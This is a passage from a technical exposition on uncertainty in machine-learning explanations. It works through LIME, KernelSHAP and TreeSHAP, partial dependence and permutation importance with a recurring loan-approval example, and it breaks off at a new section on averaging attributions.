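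There is no generally accepted way to choose the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls the choice heuristic and particularly difficult with many features. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against fit, but it has to run LIME many times. A very narrow neighbourhood is risky as a default because it produces tiny weights, which Tan and colleagues found made LIME unstable on images.

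Burger shows how much a LIME explanation can depend on how the samples are drawn. For 250 people in census data, he kept LIME's fitting procedure but drew the samples from real records of similar people. Redrawing the samples in the same way changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Switching to LIME's own sampler changed it in 90% of cases and nearly tripled the squared error on similar people. The two samplers differ in several respects, including how far they spread, so the width alone may not explain the gap. An interval computed with either sampler would have covered only the variation between repeated draws from that sampler.

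BayesLIME and EAGLE both compute their intervals after fixing the width, so neither interval includes this source of error. Analysts can examine it by refitting the surrogate at several widths. In standard LIME for tabular data, this requires no new model queries, because the width affects only the weights. For the loan applicant, moving $w$ from 0.1 to 0.64 changes the coefficient from −0.16 to −0.04. That range cannot be given a probability such as 95%, because nobody has a probability distribution over the right width, but it would alert the applicant to the coefficient's sensitivity to the width, which a narrow credible interval would hide.

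## SHAP computed two ways: by sampling and from tree structure

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, with no neighbourhood width to choose. Anyone who can query a model can estimate each feature's share by sampling. If the model consists of decision trees, TreeSHAP can calculate the shares exactly from the trees' structure. When both methods use the same rule for missing features, they target the same values, so comparing them shows how much access to a model's internals improves a local explanation.

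### Dividing up a prediction

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are features and the winnings are the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in $v$. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

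$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The loan model predicts a 0.90 probability of approval for a high earner with an existing loan. Its average prediction is 0.55. The prediction is 0.80 when only the income is known and 0.55 when only the existing loan is known.

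| Order | Credit to income | Credit to loan |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Loan first | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The loan's Shapley value is the wrong number for someone deciding whether to pay off the loan. Without the loan, this applicant's probability would be 0.70, so the loan raises it by 0.20, four times its Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because it compares having a loan with not knowing whether there is one, and because half the weight in its average goes to the order in which income is still unknown.

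Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) explain in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means the features' shares and the average prediction add up to the prediction. Missingness means a feature that never changes $v$ gets a share of zero. Consistency means a feature's share cannot fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

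Their example of consistency uses two small trees that score the risk of a disease. The first tree gives 80 points to patients with both fever and a cough, and none to anyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of the cough rises from 30 to 35. An older method, by Saabas, adds the symptoms only in the order the tree splits on them. Its value for the cough falls from 40 to 25 because the second tree splits on the cough first. The researchers also told 34 people that this patient scored 60 points above the average under the first tree, and asked them to divide those points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values.

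### KernelSHAP

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets $S$, so methods that query the model have to sample. One option is to draw random orders and average the credits. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It draws random sets of features, estimates $v$ for each by filling in the other features from a background sample, and fits an additive surrogate to the results. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight of a set with $k$ of the $M$ features as

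$$\pi(S) \propto \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, which amounts to infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the average prediction exactly for the empty set and the actual prediction exactly for the full set.

For the loan applicant, the regression returns 0.30 and 0.05. The surrogate still fits imperfectly, giving 0.85 instead of the true 0.80 when only income is known. In LIME, such a misfit could push a coefficient away from the effect the user cared about. Here the target is the Shapley value, and a regression over all sets returns it exactly, however badly the surrogate fits the sets between the empty set and the full set.

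Regression usually has less computation error than sampling orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found it much more accurate for non-linear models, including a dense decision tree with ten features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) measures the remaining error by computing several independent estimates from smaller samples along the way. It recommends stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. In the loan example the gap is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.0025. Variance is proportional to $1/n$, so if the standard deviation is 0.01 after 1,000 samples, reaching the threshold should take about 16,000.

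More recent samplers are designed to reduce the variance further. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) works in rounds and carries a running average of the estimates from each round to the next. Bayesian versions of SHAP, such as BayesSHAP, which is closely related to BayesLIME, report the uncertainty as credible intervals. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this approach alongside classical measures of predictive uncertainty.

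### TreeSHAP

The loan model can be written as a tree with four leaves that splits first on income and then on the loan. An algorithm can find $v(S)$ from a tree by working down from the top. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the applicant's branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Repeating this for every set takes on the order of $TL2^M$ steps, where $T$ is the number of trees and $L$ is the largest number of leaves in any tree.

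TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach the current branch. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. At each leaf, it calculates a coefficient for every feature on the path, multiplies it by the leaf's value and adds the product to that feature's share. A path contains at most $D$ features, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, and each coefficient takes up to $D$ steps to calculate. The work is therefore at most proportional to $D^2$ per leaf and $TLD^2$ for the whole model.

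For the high earner with a loan, the loan's share adds up like this:

| Leaf | Approval probability | Coefficient for the loan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no loan | 0.4 | −0.125 | −0.0500 |
| Low income, loan | 0.2 | +0.125 | +0.0250 |
| High income, no loan | 0.7 | −0.375 | −0.2625 |
| High income, loan | 0.9 | +0.375 | +0.3375 |
| Total | | | +0.0500 |

Each coefficient is the average change in the chance of reaching that leaf when the loan becomes known. For the last leaf, the chance rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if income is unknown, and from 0.5 to 1 if it is known, so the average rise is 0.375.

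Using the tree structure takes much less computation for large models. With 100 features there are more than $10^{30}$ sets of features, but Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

### Days and years of sampling

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a model that predicted whether patients with chronic kidney disease would have kidney failure within four years. The data covered 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits and 333 features. Every method filled in missing features from the same reference case, which had average values, so that all of them estimated the same quantities. The researchers then counted how many model queries the samplers needed before the standard deviation between runs fell below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect.

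TreeSHAP had zero estimation variability because it does not sample. Explaining the dataset by sampling would have taken almost 2 CPU days. This figure and the one for interactions below are lower bounds, since they count only the time spent querying the model, and a larger reference sample would have taken longer.

Two days is manageable, at about 15 seconds for each of the 10,745 visits, and the researchers accept that sampling is often practical for individual explanations. The case for TreeSHAP is much stronger for SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own contribution from its joint contribution with each other feature. Without TreeSHAP, computing these would have taken over 3 CPU years.

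The loan example shows why someone might want them. Together, income and the loan add 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds when it is the only known feature. SHAP gives each feature 0.05 of this. Without those shares, income contributes 0.25 and the loan contributes zero, so the loan's whole contribution comes from its combination with a high income.

### Why two exact programs can disagree

The calculation so far assumed that income and loans are independent. When they are dependent, the marginal and conditional rules give different answers, and the tree traversal described above follows a third rule, called path-dependent. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as possible definitions of $v$.

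Suppose again that 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have loans. The average prediction is then 0.61, and the high earner with a loan is 0.29 above it. Each row of this table divides the 0.29 exactly:

| Missing-feature rule | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | 0.195 | 0.095 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on the loan first | 0.165 | 0.125 |

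The last two rows come from trees that make identical predictions for everyone. Lundberg, Erion and Lee present the traversal as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but it uses only part of the dependence between features. In the tree that splits on income first, knowing that someone has a loan does not change the 50:50 weights at the income split, even though 80% of people with loans are high earners. An applicant could reasonably object to an explanation that changes sign when a programmer rearranges the tree without changing any decision.

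Lundberg and colleagues' TreeExplainer software used the path-dependent rule by default and offered the marginal rule as an option. KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal rule. An analyst could therefore run KernelSHAP until its computation error was negligible and still get a different answer from TreeExplainer's default output.

Even under the marginal rule, TreeSHAP's values are exact only for the background sample it averages over. Lundberg and colleagues used a sample of 200 cases, so their values are only estimates for the population those cases came from.

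### Exact values from a different model

Exact SHAP values can also change when the model is retrained. Suppose the bank retrains the loan model on new data and the interaction term drops from 0.4 to 0.2. A high earner with a loan now has an approval probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. In the independent case, the last product in the TreeSHAP table falls from 0.3375 to 0.2625, and the loan's contribution moves from +0.05 to −0.025. TreeSHAP would compute both contributions without error, but the applicant would first be told that the loan raised the predicted chance of approval and later that it lowered it.

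The direct way to measure this variation is to retrain many times. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw bootstrap samples of the data, fit a new model to each, and compute SHAP values for the cases left out of that sample. For each fit they add up the absolute SHAP values of a feature over those cases. They then combine the totals from all fits into one score:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

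$P_{0j}$ is the proportion of fits in which feature $j$ contributes nothing, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature scores highly if models use it often, heavily and to a similar extent each time.

The score was tested on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. The models were boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees fitted in sequence.

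| | Real signals in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest signal |
|---|---|---|
| One run of SHAP | 4 in the text, 5 in the results table | 670 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 317 |
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 85 |

The strongest signal scored zero in the single run but ranked first across 1,000 refits. TreeSHAP gives zero to any feature that the trees never use, so a zero can be accurate for the fitted model and still badly misleading about the world. The signal did not score zero in any of the 1,000 refits, so the single run was atypical and the comparison probably exaggerates how often one run misses the signal.

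The simulation supports using ten refits when 1,000 would take too much computation, at least for finding the stronger signals. It provides less evidence about local explanations, because RoSHAP scores describe totals over many cases. A feature with a stable total could still have an unstable SHAP value for one person.

### Borrowing variation from inside a forest

Retraining needs the original data and a lot of computing time. A random forest already contains many trees, each grown on a different resample, so their disagreement might be a substitute. Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *UbiQTree*, build on this idea. They repeatedly draw random weights for the trees of one fitted forest, favouring trees that predict well on cases they were not trained on. Each draw produces a smaller forest, for which they run TreeSHAP. They then split the variance of a feature's SHAP values over datasets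 and models into three terms:

$$\text{Var}(\phi_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}_f(\phi_i \mid D)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_f(\mathbb{E}_D[\phi_i \mid f])}_{\text{epistemic}} - \underbrace{\mathcal{C}(f,D)}_{\text{entanglement}}$$

The software estimates the first term from the spread between trees within each small forest, and the second from the spread between the small forests' averages. Here "aleatoric" means disagreement between trees, which comes from randomness in training, although researchers usually reserve the word for noise in the data that more data would not remove.

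The formula itself is doubtful. By the standard law of total variance, the total equals the average variance within datasets plus the variance between the datasets' averages, with no third term. UbiQTree replaces the second part with the variance between models' averages and adds a covariance, called entanglement, to make up the difference, but the covariance does not always do so. If SHAP values depended only on the dataset, and the model's randomness were independent of it, all three terms would be zero even though the values varied. The software also calculates entanglement as the covariance between a mean and a variance, which has different units from the other terms and so cannot be added to them.

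The spread between small forests is still informative by itself. Dubey and colleagues measured it on three medical datasets. "Sign stability" in the table is their measure of how consistently a feature pushes the prediction in one direction.

| Data and predicted class | Standard deviation, top three features | Sign stability | Correlation of importance with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, stay of 3 to 7 days | 0.10 to 0.15 | 47% to 73% | 0.89 |
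| Ovarian cancer, high risk | 0.02 to 0.03 | 31% to 56% | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer, survival | 0.03 | 96% to 98% | 0.79 |

The intensive-care forest predicted length of stay well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 94.7%, yet its explanations varied the most. Accurate predictions evidently do not guarantee stable explanations. The ovarian cancer results also show that explanations can be unstable even when the standard deviation is small, because contributions close to zero can change sign with very little variation.

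In any model, larger contributions will tend to have larger standard deviations, because a feature that contributes almost nothing has little room to vary. Dubey and colleagues are alarmed that the most important features are also the least stable, which they call a "trust deficit", but this correlation is less worrying than it sounds. Comparing the spread with the size of the contribution would be a better test.

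The absolute figures may also be too high. The analysis of the intensive-care data used 100 trees and a concentration of 0.5 for the random weights. At that concentration, a typical draw puts most of its weight on one or two trees, so the spread mostly reflects how much individual trees differ. Doctors would use the average over 100 trees, which should be considerably more stable.

### A few more observations

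Zhu and colleagues ask a narrower question: if the splits of a tree stay fixed, how much could a feature's share change when a few more cases arrive with unknown outcomes? Suppose $n$ of the $N$ training cases in a leaf had the predicted outcome, so the leaf's value is $n/N$. With $m$ extra cases, the value could be anywhere in

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

As the TreeSHAP table showed, a feature's share is a weighted sum of leaf values, with coefficients that do not depend on those values. An interval for each leaf value therefore gives an interval for the share. The user chooses only the total number of extra cases, and the pessimistic version of the method places them where they move the share furthest.

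Their toy tree has four leaves with 60, 50, 30 and 50 training cases. To illustrate the lower bound, they assume that the leaves have sensitivities $\alpha$ of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50, and they add six cases one at a time. A new case in a leaf that already has $m$ extra cases lowers the bound by

$$\alpha\,\frac{N}{(N+m)(N+m+1)}$$

The first case goes to leaf 1, where it lowers the bound by 0.0098. The next two go to leaves 4 and 3, because a second case in leaf 1 would have less effect than the first. In the end leaf 1 has three extra cases, leaf 4 has two, leaf 3 has one and leaf 2 has none. The bound is then 0.0575 below the original share. If the cases instead arrive at random in proportion to the leaves' sizes, the expected drop is 0.0558.

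If the loan tree has 50 training cases in each leaf and two cases are added to the tree, the complete interval for the loan's share of 0.05 runs from 0.037 to 0.060. The share is lowest if both added cases are refused high earners with loans, and highest if both are refused high earners without loans. The share would become negative only after nine extra refusals of high earners with loans. The retrained model's value of −0.025 is far outside the two-case interval because retraining changed the leaf by much more than two cases could.

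On real data, Zhu and colleagues use the intervals to decide which rankings to trust. For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, the contributions largest in size came from blood glucose (0.137) and body mass index (0.130). With two extra cases, their intervals were 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, which overlap, so either feature could be the more important. Both intervals were well above that of age, which ended at 0.073. A doctor could therefore trust that these were the top two features, but not which of them ranked first.

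They also checked the widths against 100 bootstrap refits. For each person, they ranked the features by interval width and by how much their SHAP values varied between refits. Across four datasets, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees, whose splits can change completely when the data change slightly. For a forest, the intervals are therefore a way to find, with little computation, the features whose SHAP values would change most with retraining. They do not show how large those changes would be, because the rank correlation would be the same if every interval were ten times too narrow.

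## Partial dependence and permutation importance: global explanations of any model

Partial dependence and permutation importance describe what happens across a whole dataset when one feature changes, whereas LIME and SHAP explain the prediction for one applicant. Partial dependence measures the change in the model's average prediction, and permutation importance measures the change in its average error. Both methods are model-agnostic. Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence in 2001, and Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance the same year, originally for random forests.

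### Average predictions and average errors

To compute partial dependence at a value $x$, an analyst sets the feature to $x$ for every case in a dataset, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

$$\widehat{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(x,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ holds the other features of case $i$. Repeating the calculation for a range of values gives a curve. In the loan model, half of the applicants have low incomes. The average prediction is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 if everyone has a loan and (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 if nobody has one. The curve for the loan is therefore flat, while the curve for income rises from 0.30 to 0.80.

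Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same calculation without the averaging, giving one line per case. A low earner's line falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when the loan is added, and a high earner's rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Each line is a local explanation, and the partial dependence curve is their average. Plotting even a few lines would show the analyst that the flat curve averages out two opposite effects.

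For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

$\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $L$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Shuffling loan status changes it for half the applicants, which moves their predictions by 0.2. If the model's probabilities are correct, moving a prediction by 0.2 raises its expected squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. The average error therefore rises by 0.02, from 0.175 to 0.195. Shuffling income raises it by 0.145.

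The loan thus has some importance despite having no average effect, because the changes cancel when averaged but their squares do not. An importance of 0.02 also does not mean that loan status predicts approval by itself. The approval rate in this population is 55% with or without a loan, so loan status improves predictions only when income is also known. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that a feature can be important without being predictive by itself. In their example, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip predicts the outcome alone, but shuffling either one makes a perfect model no better than guessing.

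### Intervals for one fixed model

If the bank only wants to describe the model it already has, the uncertainty comes from using a finite sample of applicants and from the random shuffling. Molnar and colleagues treat both explanations as averages over cases, so the usual standard error of a mean applies. For partial dependence at $x$, it is the standard deviation of the ICE curves at $x$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For permutation importance, it is the standard deviation of the individual cases' rises in error divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

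In the loan model, the ICE curves at "loan" are at 0.2 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so a sample of 100 applicants gives the partial dependence a standard error of 0.035. For the loan's importance, the rise in error after one shuffle has a standard deviation of 0.12 per applicant. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error is therefore 0.0038, and the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about 0.013 to 0.027. Averaging over many shuffles would reduce the standard error only to 0.0026, because the remaining variation comes from which applicants are in the sample and whether they were approved.

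Much of the sampling error in a partial dependence curve is in its height rather than its shape. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the curve is centred to average zero, the remaining sampling variance comes entirely from interactions with other features. For the loan, centring reduces the standard error with 100 applicants from 0.035 to 0.01, and would reduce it to zero if a loan had the same effect on everyone.

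The choice of data matters more for permutation importance than for partial dependence. Permutation importance needs cases the model was not trained on, because an overfitted model can make pure noise look important on its training data. Practitioners disagree about which data to use for partial dependence. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, using training data introduced negligible bias, and the benefit of having more data usually outweighed it.

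### Intervals for the training procedure

A fixed-model interval does not cover refitting variance. To include it, Molnar and colleagues train $m$ models on different samples, explain each one using the cases left out of its training, and average the results. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the explanation between refits. If every refit used new data, the variance of the average would be $s^2/m$. In practice, analysts have one dataset and resample it, so the refits share many records and resemble each other more than independent models would. This makes $s^2/m$ too small. Molnar and colleagues borrow a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio developed for estimates of prediction error:

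$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) s^2$$

where $n_1$ is the number of training cases and $n_2$ the number of test cases in each refit.

Suppose the bank refits its model 15 times, each time training on three quarters of its records and testing on the rest. The ratio $n_2/n_1$ is one third, so the correction raises the factor in brackets from 0.067 to 0.4 and makes the interval $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times wider. If the loan's importance averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 between refits, the 95% interval is 0.014 to 0.026 without the correction and 0.006 to 0.034 with it. With thousands of refits, the uncorrected interval would shrink to almost nothing, although the bank would have no more data. The corrected interval would stop shrinking because $n_2/n_1$ does not depend on the number of refits.

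The correction assumes that the similarity between two refits depends only on how many records they share, which is usually wrong. Molnar and colleagues checked how well it works on simulated data. These are their results for 15 refits on bootstrap samples of 1,000 cases, where the true relationship was linear:

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Partial dependence, uncorrected | Partial dependence, corrected | Permutation importance, uncorrected | Permutation importance, corrected |
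|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Single tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

Across all their settings, coverage ranged from 21% to 68% without the correction and from 59% to 99% with it. They recommend about 15 refits because coverage got worse with more refits.

The correction may work less well on real data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested it on estimates of model performance for about 1,800 datasets. Nominal 95% intervals from cross-validation had about 55% coverage without the correction and 76% with it. These intervals were for performance rather than explanations, but the formula is the same, so it seems prudent to assume that corrected intervals for explanations are also somewhat too narrow.

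The coverage figures in the table are also limited because they measure how often the intervals contain the average explanation over all models that the training procedure could produce, which may differ from the true relationship in the data. When Molnar and colleagues fitted linear models to non-linear data and drew new data for each refit, the intervals for partial dependence still reached 95% coverage, even though no straight line can match a curved relationship.

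Some models, such as Gaussian processes, estimate their own uncertainty, so a model-specific method can draw a band around the curve from a single fit. Molnar and colleagues compared this approach with refitting on simulated data. For a linear model of the correct form and 200 records, the model-specific bands covered the true curve 34% of the time, compared with 95% for the bands from 15 refits. The model-specific bands left out the sampling error from averaging over a finite set of cases. That error was large here, so including it would presumably close much of the gap.

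### Pupils and patients

Freiesleben and colleagues drew both kinds of band for their fictional researcher, who uses a neural network to study how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics among pupils in Portugal. At each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over pupils with that grade. To have enough pupils at every grade, she adds six copies of the data in which everyone's Portuguese grade is up to three points higher or lower.

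The band for the fixed network, which covered only the error from averaging, was narrow. The band that also covered retraining was much wider, so most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than from estimating the curve. The researcher could be confident in the relationship for grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, where the training data included few pupils, the true average could be far from the curve. Even the wider band has its stated coverage only if the networks are right on average, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues call strong and untestable.

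Molnar and colleagues found that retraining can also change the ranking of features. They trained a random forest to predict heart disease in 918 patients and measured importance with a conditional version of the method, described below. The single forest ranked cholesterol among the most important features. The average over 15 refits instead ranked the type of chest pain and the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram highest, followed by sex and a measure from exercise tests. Only the top two had intervals that excluded zero. The single forest's curve for age also had a bump around 50 that was smoother in the average, so at least part of the bump came from that one fit.

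### Missing data

Golchian and Wright tested how filling in missing values affects intervals computed from refitted models. They simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and filled the gaps in several ways. They then refitted models on each completed dataset and counted how often the intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and average SHAP values contained the average explanation that models trained on complete data would give.

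Filling gaps with a feature's average performed particularly badly for permutation importance and SHAP. It removes extreme values, so important features, such as alcohol in the wine data, looked weaker. The intervals for permutation importance also narrowed as more data went missing, so an analyst would have appeared more certain with 40% of the values missing than with complete data.

MissForest, which predicts each missing value with random forests, worked about as well as having complete data when 10% of the values were missing, but did poorly at 40%. It tended to overstate importance, possibly because it also uses the outcome to fill in the features.

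Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases when combined with the variance correction. Sometimes coverage was better than with complete data. Golchian and Wright attribute this to multiple imputation overstating the variance and bootstrapping understating it, so that the two errors happened to cancel. They warn that the errors might not cancel elsewhere. For the partial dependence of linear models, every method did considerably worse when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as it would if applicants with low incomes tended to leave the income field blank.

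### Queries on unrealistic inputs

Suppose the bank has never seen a low earner with an existing loan. The model still makes a prediction for such an applicant, but no data constrain it. If the prediction is 0.2, the partial dependence curve for the loan is flat at 0.55, as before. If it is 0.6, the curve rises from 0.55 to 0.75. Both versions of the model make identical predictions for every applicant the bank has had, so no test on real applicants could show which curve is better.

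In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that this problem makes permutation methods highly misleading when features depend on each other. They give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy values produces records of pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had the same weight, so they should have been equally important. When all features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger. The linear models still ranked everything correctly. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only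 reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler example shows how the error arises. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ creates cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, which do not occur in the training data. Each tree in the forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. For a shuffled case, that leaf may contain training cases with a low $x_1$ or cases with a high $x_2$, which mostly have a high $x_1$ too. Changing $x_2$ therefore shifts the prediction, and $x_2$ looks important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

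Neural networks' predictions vary more from one network to the next as inputs move away from the data, so intervals based on refitting should widen and give some warning. The intervals are less likely to widen for forests, whose errors tend to be the same after every refit. A fixed-model interval gives no warning for either, and more evaluation data only narrow it around an average that includes people who could not exist.

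In an extreme example from Ewald and colleagues, two identical features are unrelated to the outcome, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real data this difference is always zero, which is the best possible prediction, and the squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ makes the difference nonzero and raises the error to 3, so a useless feature gets an importance of 2. Such a model can arise by accident. In one of their simulations, a fitted linear model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two near-identical features that were unrelated to the outcome, and both appeared relevant under permutation importance.

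Software now offers the corrected intervals as a standard option, which makes them easy to overinterpret. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) demonstrate them in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring importance, on simulated data where $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. For boosted trees refitted ten times, the corrected interval for the permutation importance of $x_2$ was 0.0005 to 0.0017 (in units of $R^2$, the share of variance explained), which excludes zero. Such models may well use $x_2$ slightly, but $x_2$ adds no information about the outcome beyond what $x_1$ provides.

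### Conditional and leave-out importance

Two common methods avoid unrealistic inputs. Conditional importance draws the replacement values by the conditional missing-feature rule, so a low earner gets the loan status of another low earner. Leave-out importance, often called LOCO for "leave one covariate out", retrains the model without the feature and measures how much the error grows. Unlike permutation importance, both measure what the feature adds once the other features are known, so neither is simply a more accurate version of it.

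The loan model shows the difference if one assumes that its probabilities are correct and that the retrained model is the best possible without the loan:

| Importance of the loan | Income and loans independent | 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have loans |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Conditional | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Leave-out | 0.010 | 0.006 |

When income and loans are related, income already contains much of the information in loan status, so the conditional and leave-out figures fall. The leave-out figure is half the conditional one because the retrained model can make an intermediate prediction for each income group, whereas conditional importance gives the original model a random loan status that is often wrong. Hooker and Mentch derive the same factor of two for linear models.

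These measures can understate a feature's importance. If the bank recorded income in both euros and dollars, leaving out either column would not make the predictions worse, so both would get an importance of zero. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together as well as separately.

The choice of importance measure can change practical decisions. Hooker and Mentch compared a forest's standard permutation importance with a version that retrains the model after shuffling, using data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high on the standard measure but quite low after retraining. Someone who used the standard measure to keep only the top features could therefore have chosen temperature over the year, which might have harmed later analysis.

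Partial dependence also has a conditional version, which Freiesleben and colleagues used for the pupils. When 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have loans, the conditional curve for the loan rises from 0.46 to 0.76 because most people with loans are high earners, while the ordinary curve stays flat. A manager who wants to forecast approvals among people with loans needs the conditional curve, but an applicant who read it as the effect of getting a loan would be badly misled.

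Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are closer to what that applicant wants. They divide a feature's range into narrow intervals, measure how the prediction changes across each interval for the people whose real values lie in it, and add up the average changes. Every query therefore stays close to a real person's data. ALE needs more data, however, because each interval contains only some of the cases, and Heiß and colleagues found it particularly sensitive to sample size.

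An advantage of conditional importance is that a non-zero true value always means that the feature is associated with the outcome given the other features, as Ewald and colleagues note. But the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other, and Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for the error in this step. In the *xplainfi* example with a random forest, $x_2$ had a conditional importance of 0.004, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.11), compared with 3.06 for $x_1$.

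Leave-out importance avoids that estimation step but requires training a new model for every feature. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds the calculation into an ensemble of models trained on small random subsets of the cases and features. In simulations, its 90% intervals reached their stated coverage in most settings and fell below it in a few.

A simpler leave-out test in *xplainfi* shows why it is important to check what the test estimates. It gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.75, but the interval, 1.05 to 1.29, does not contain that value. The estimate is probably the median rise in error over individual cases, while the interval comes from a Wilcoxon test, which concerns a different kind of midpoint. Neither is the average rise, which would be 1.44 for ideal models if the features have a variance of 1.

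The same test also found a fourth feature, pure noise, to be highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³³). This is consistent with Ewald and colleagues' results, because leave-out importance is guaranteed to indicate a real association only if both models are the best possible. A forest trained on three features can differ from one trained on four in more than the missing information, for instance in how often it splits on the useful features. The test compared two particular forests on a single held-out set. It may have correctly detected that one predicted slightly better, but that difference does not show whether the noise feature is related to the outcome.

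## Averaging local attributions into a global ranking

An analyst with SHAP values for a thousand applicants usually wants one number per feature. The most common choice is the mean absolute SHAP value,

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|$$

where $\phi_j(x^{(i)})$ is feature $j$'s share of the prediction for applicant $i$. Some analysts average the squares instead. Popular software plots features in order of such averages, and some algorithms use them to decide which features to keep. Neither calculation uses the actual outcomes, so both measure how far a feature moves predictions, not whether it improves them.

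### Direction, subgroups and rare cases

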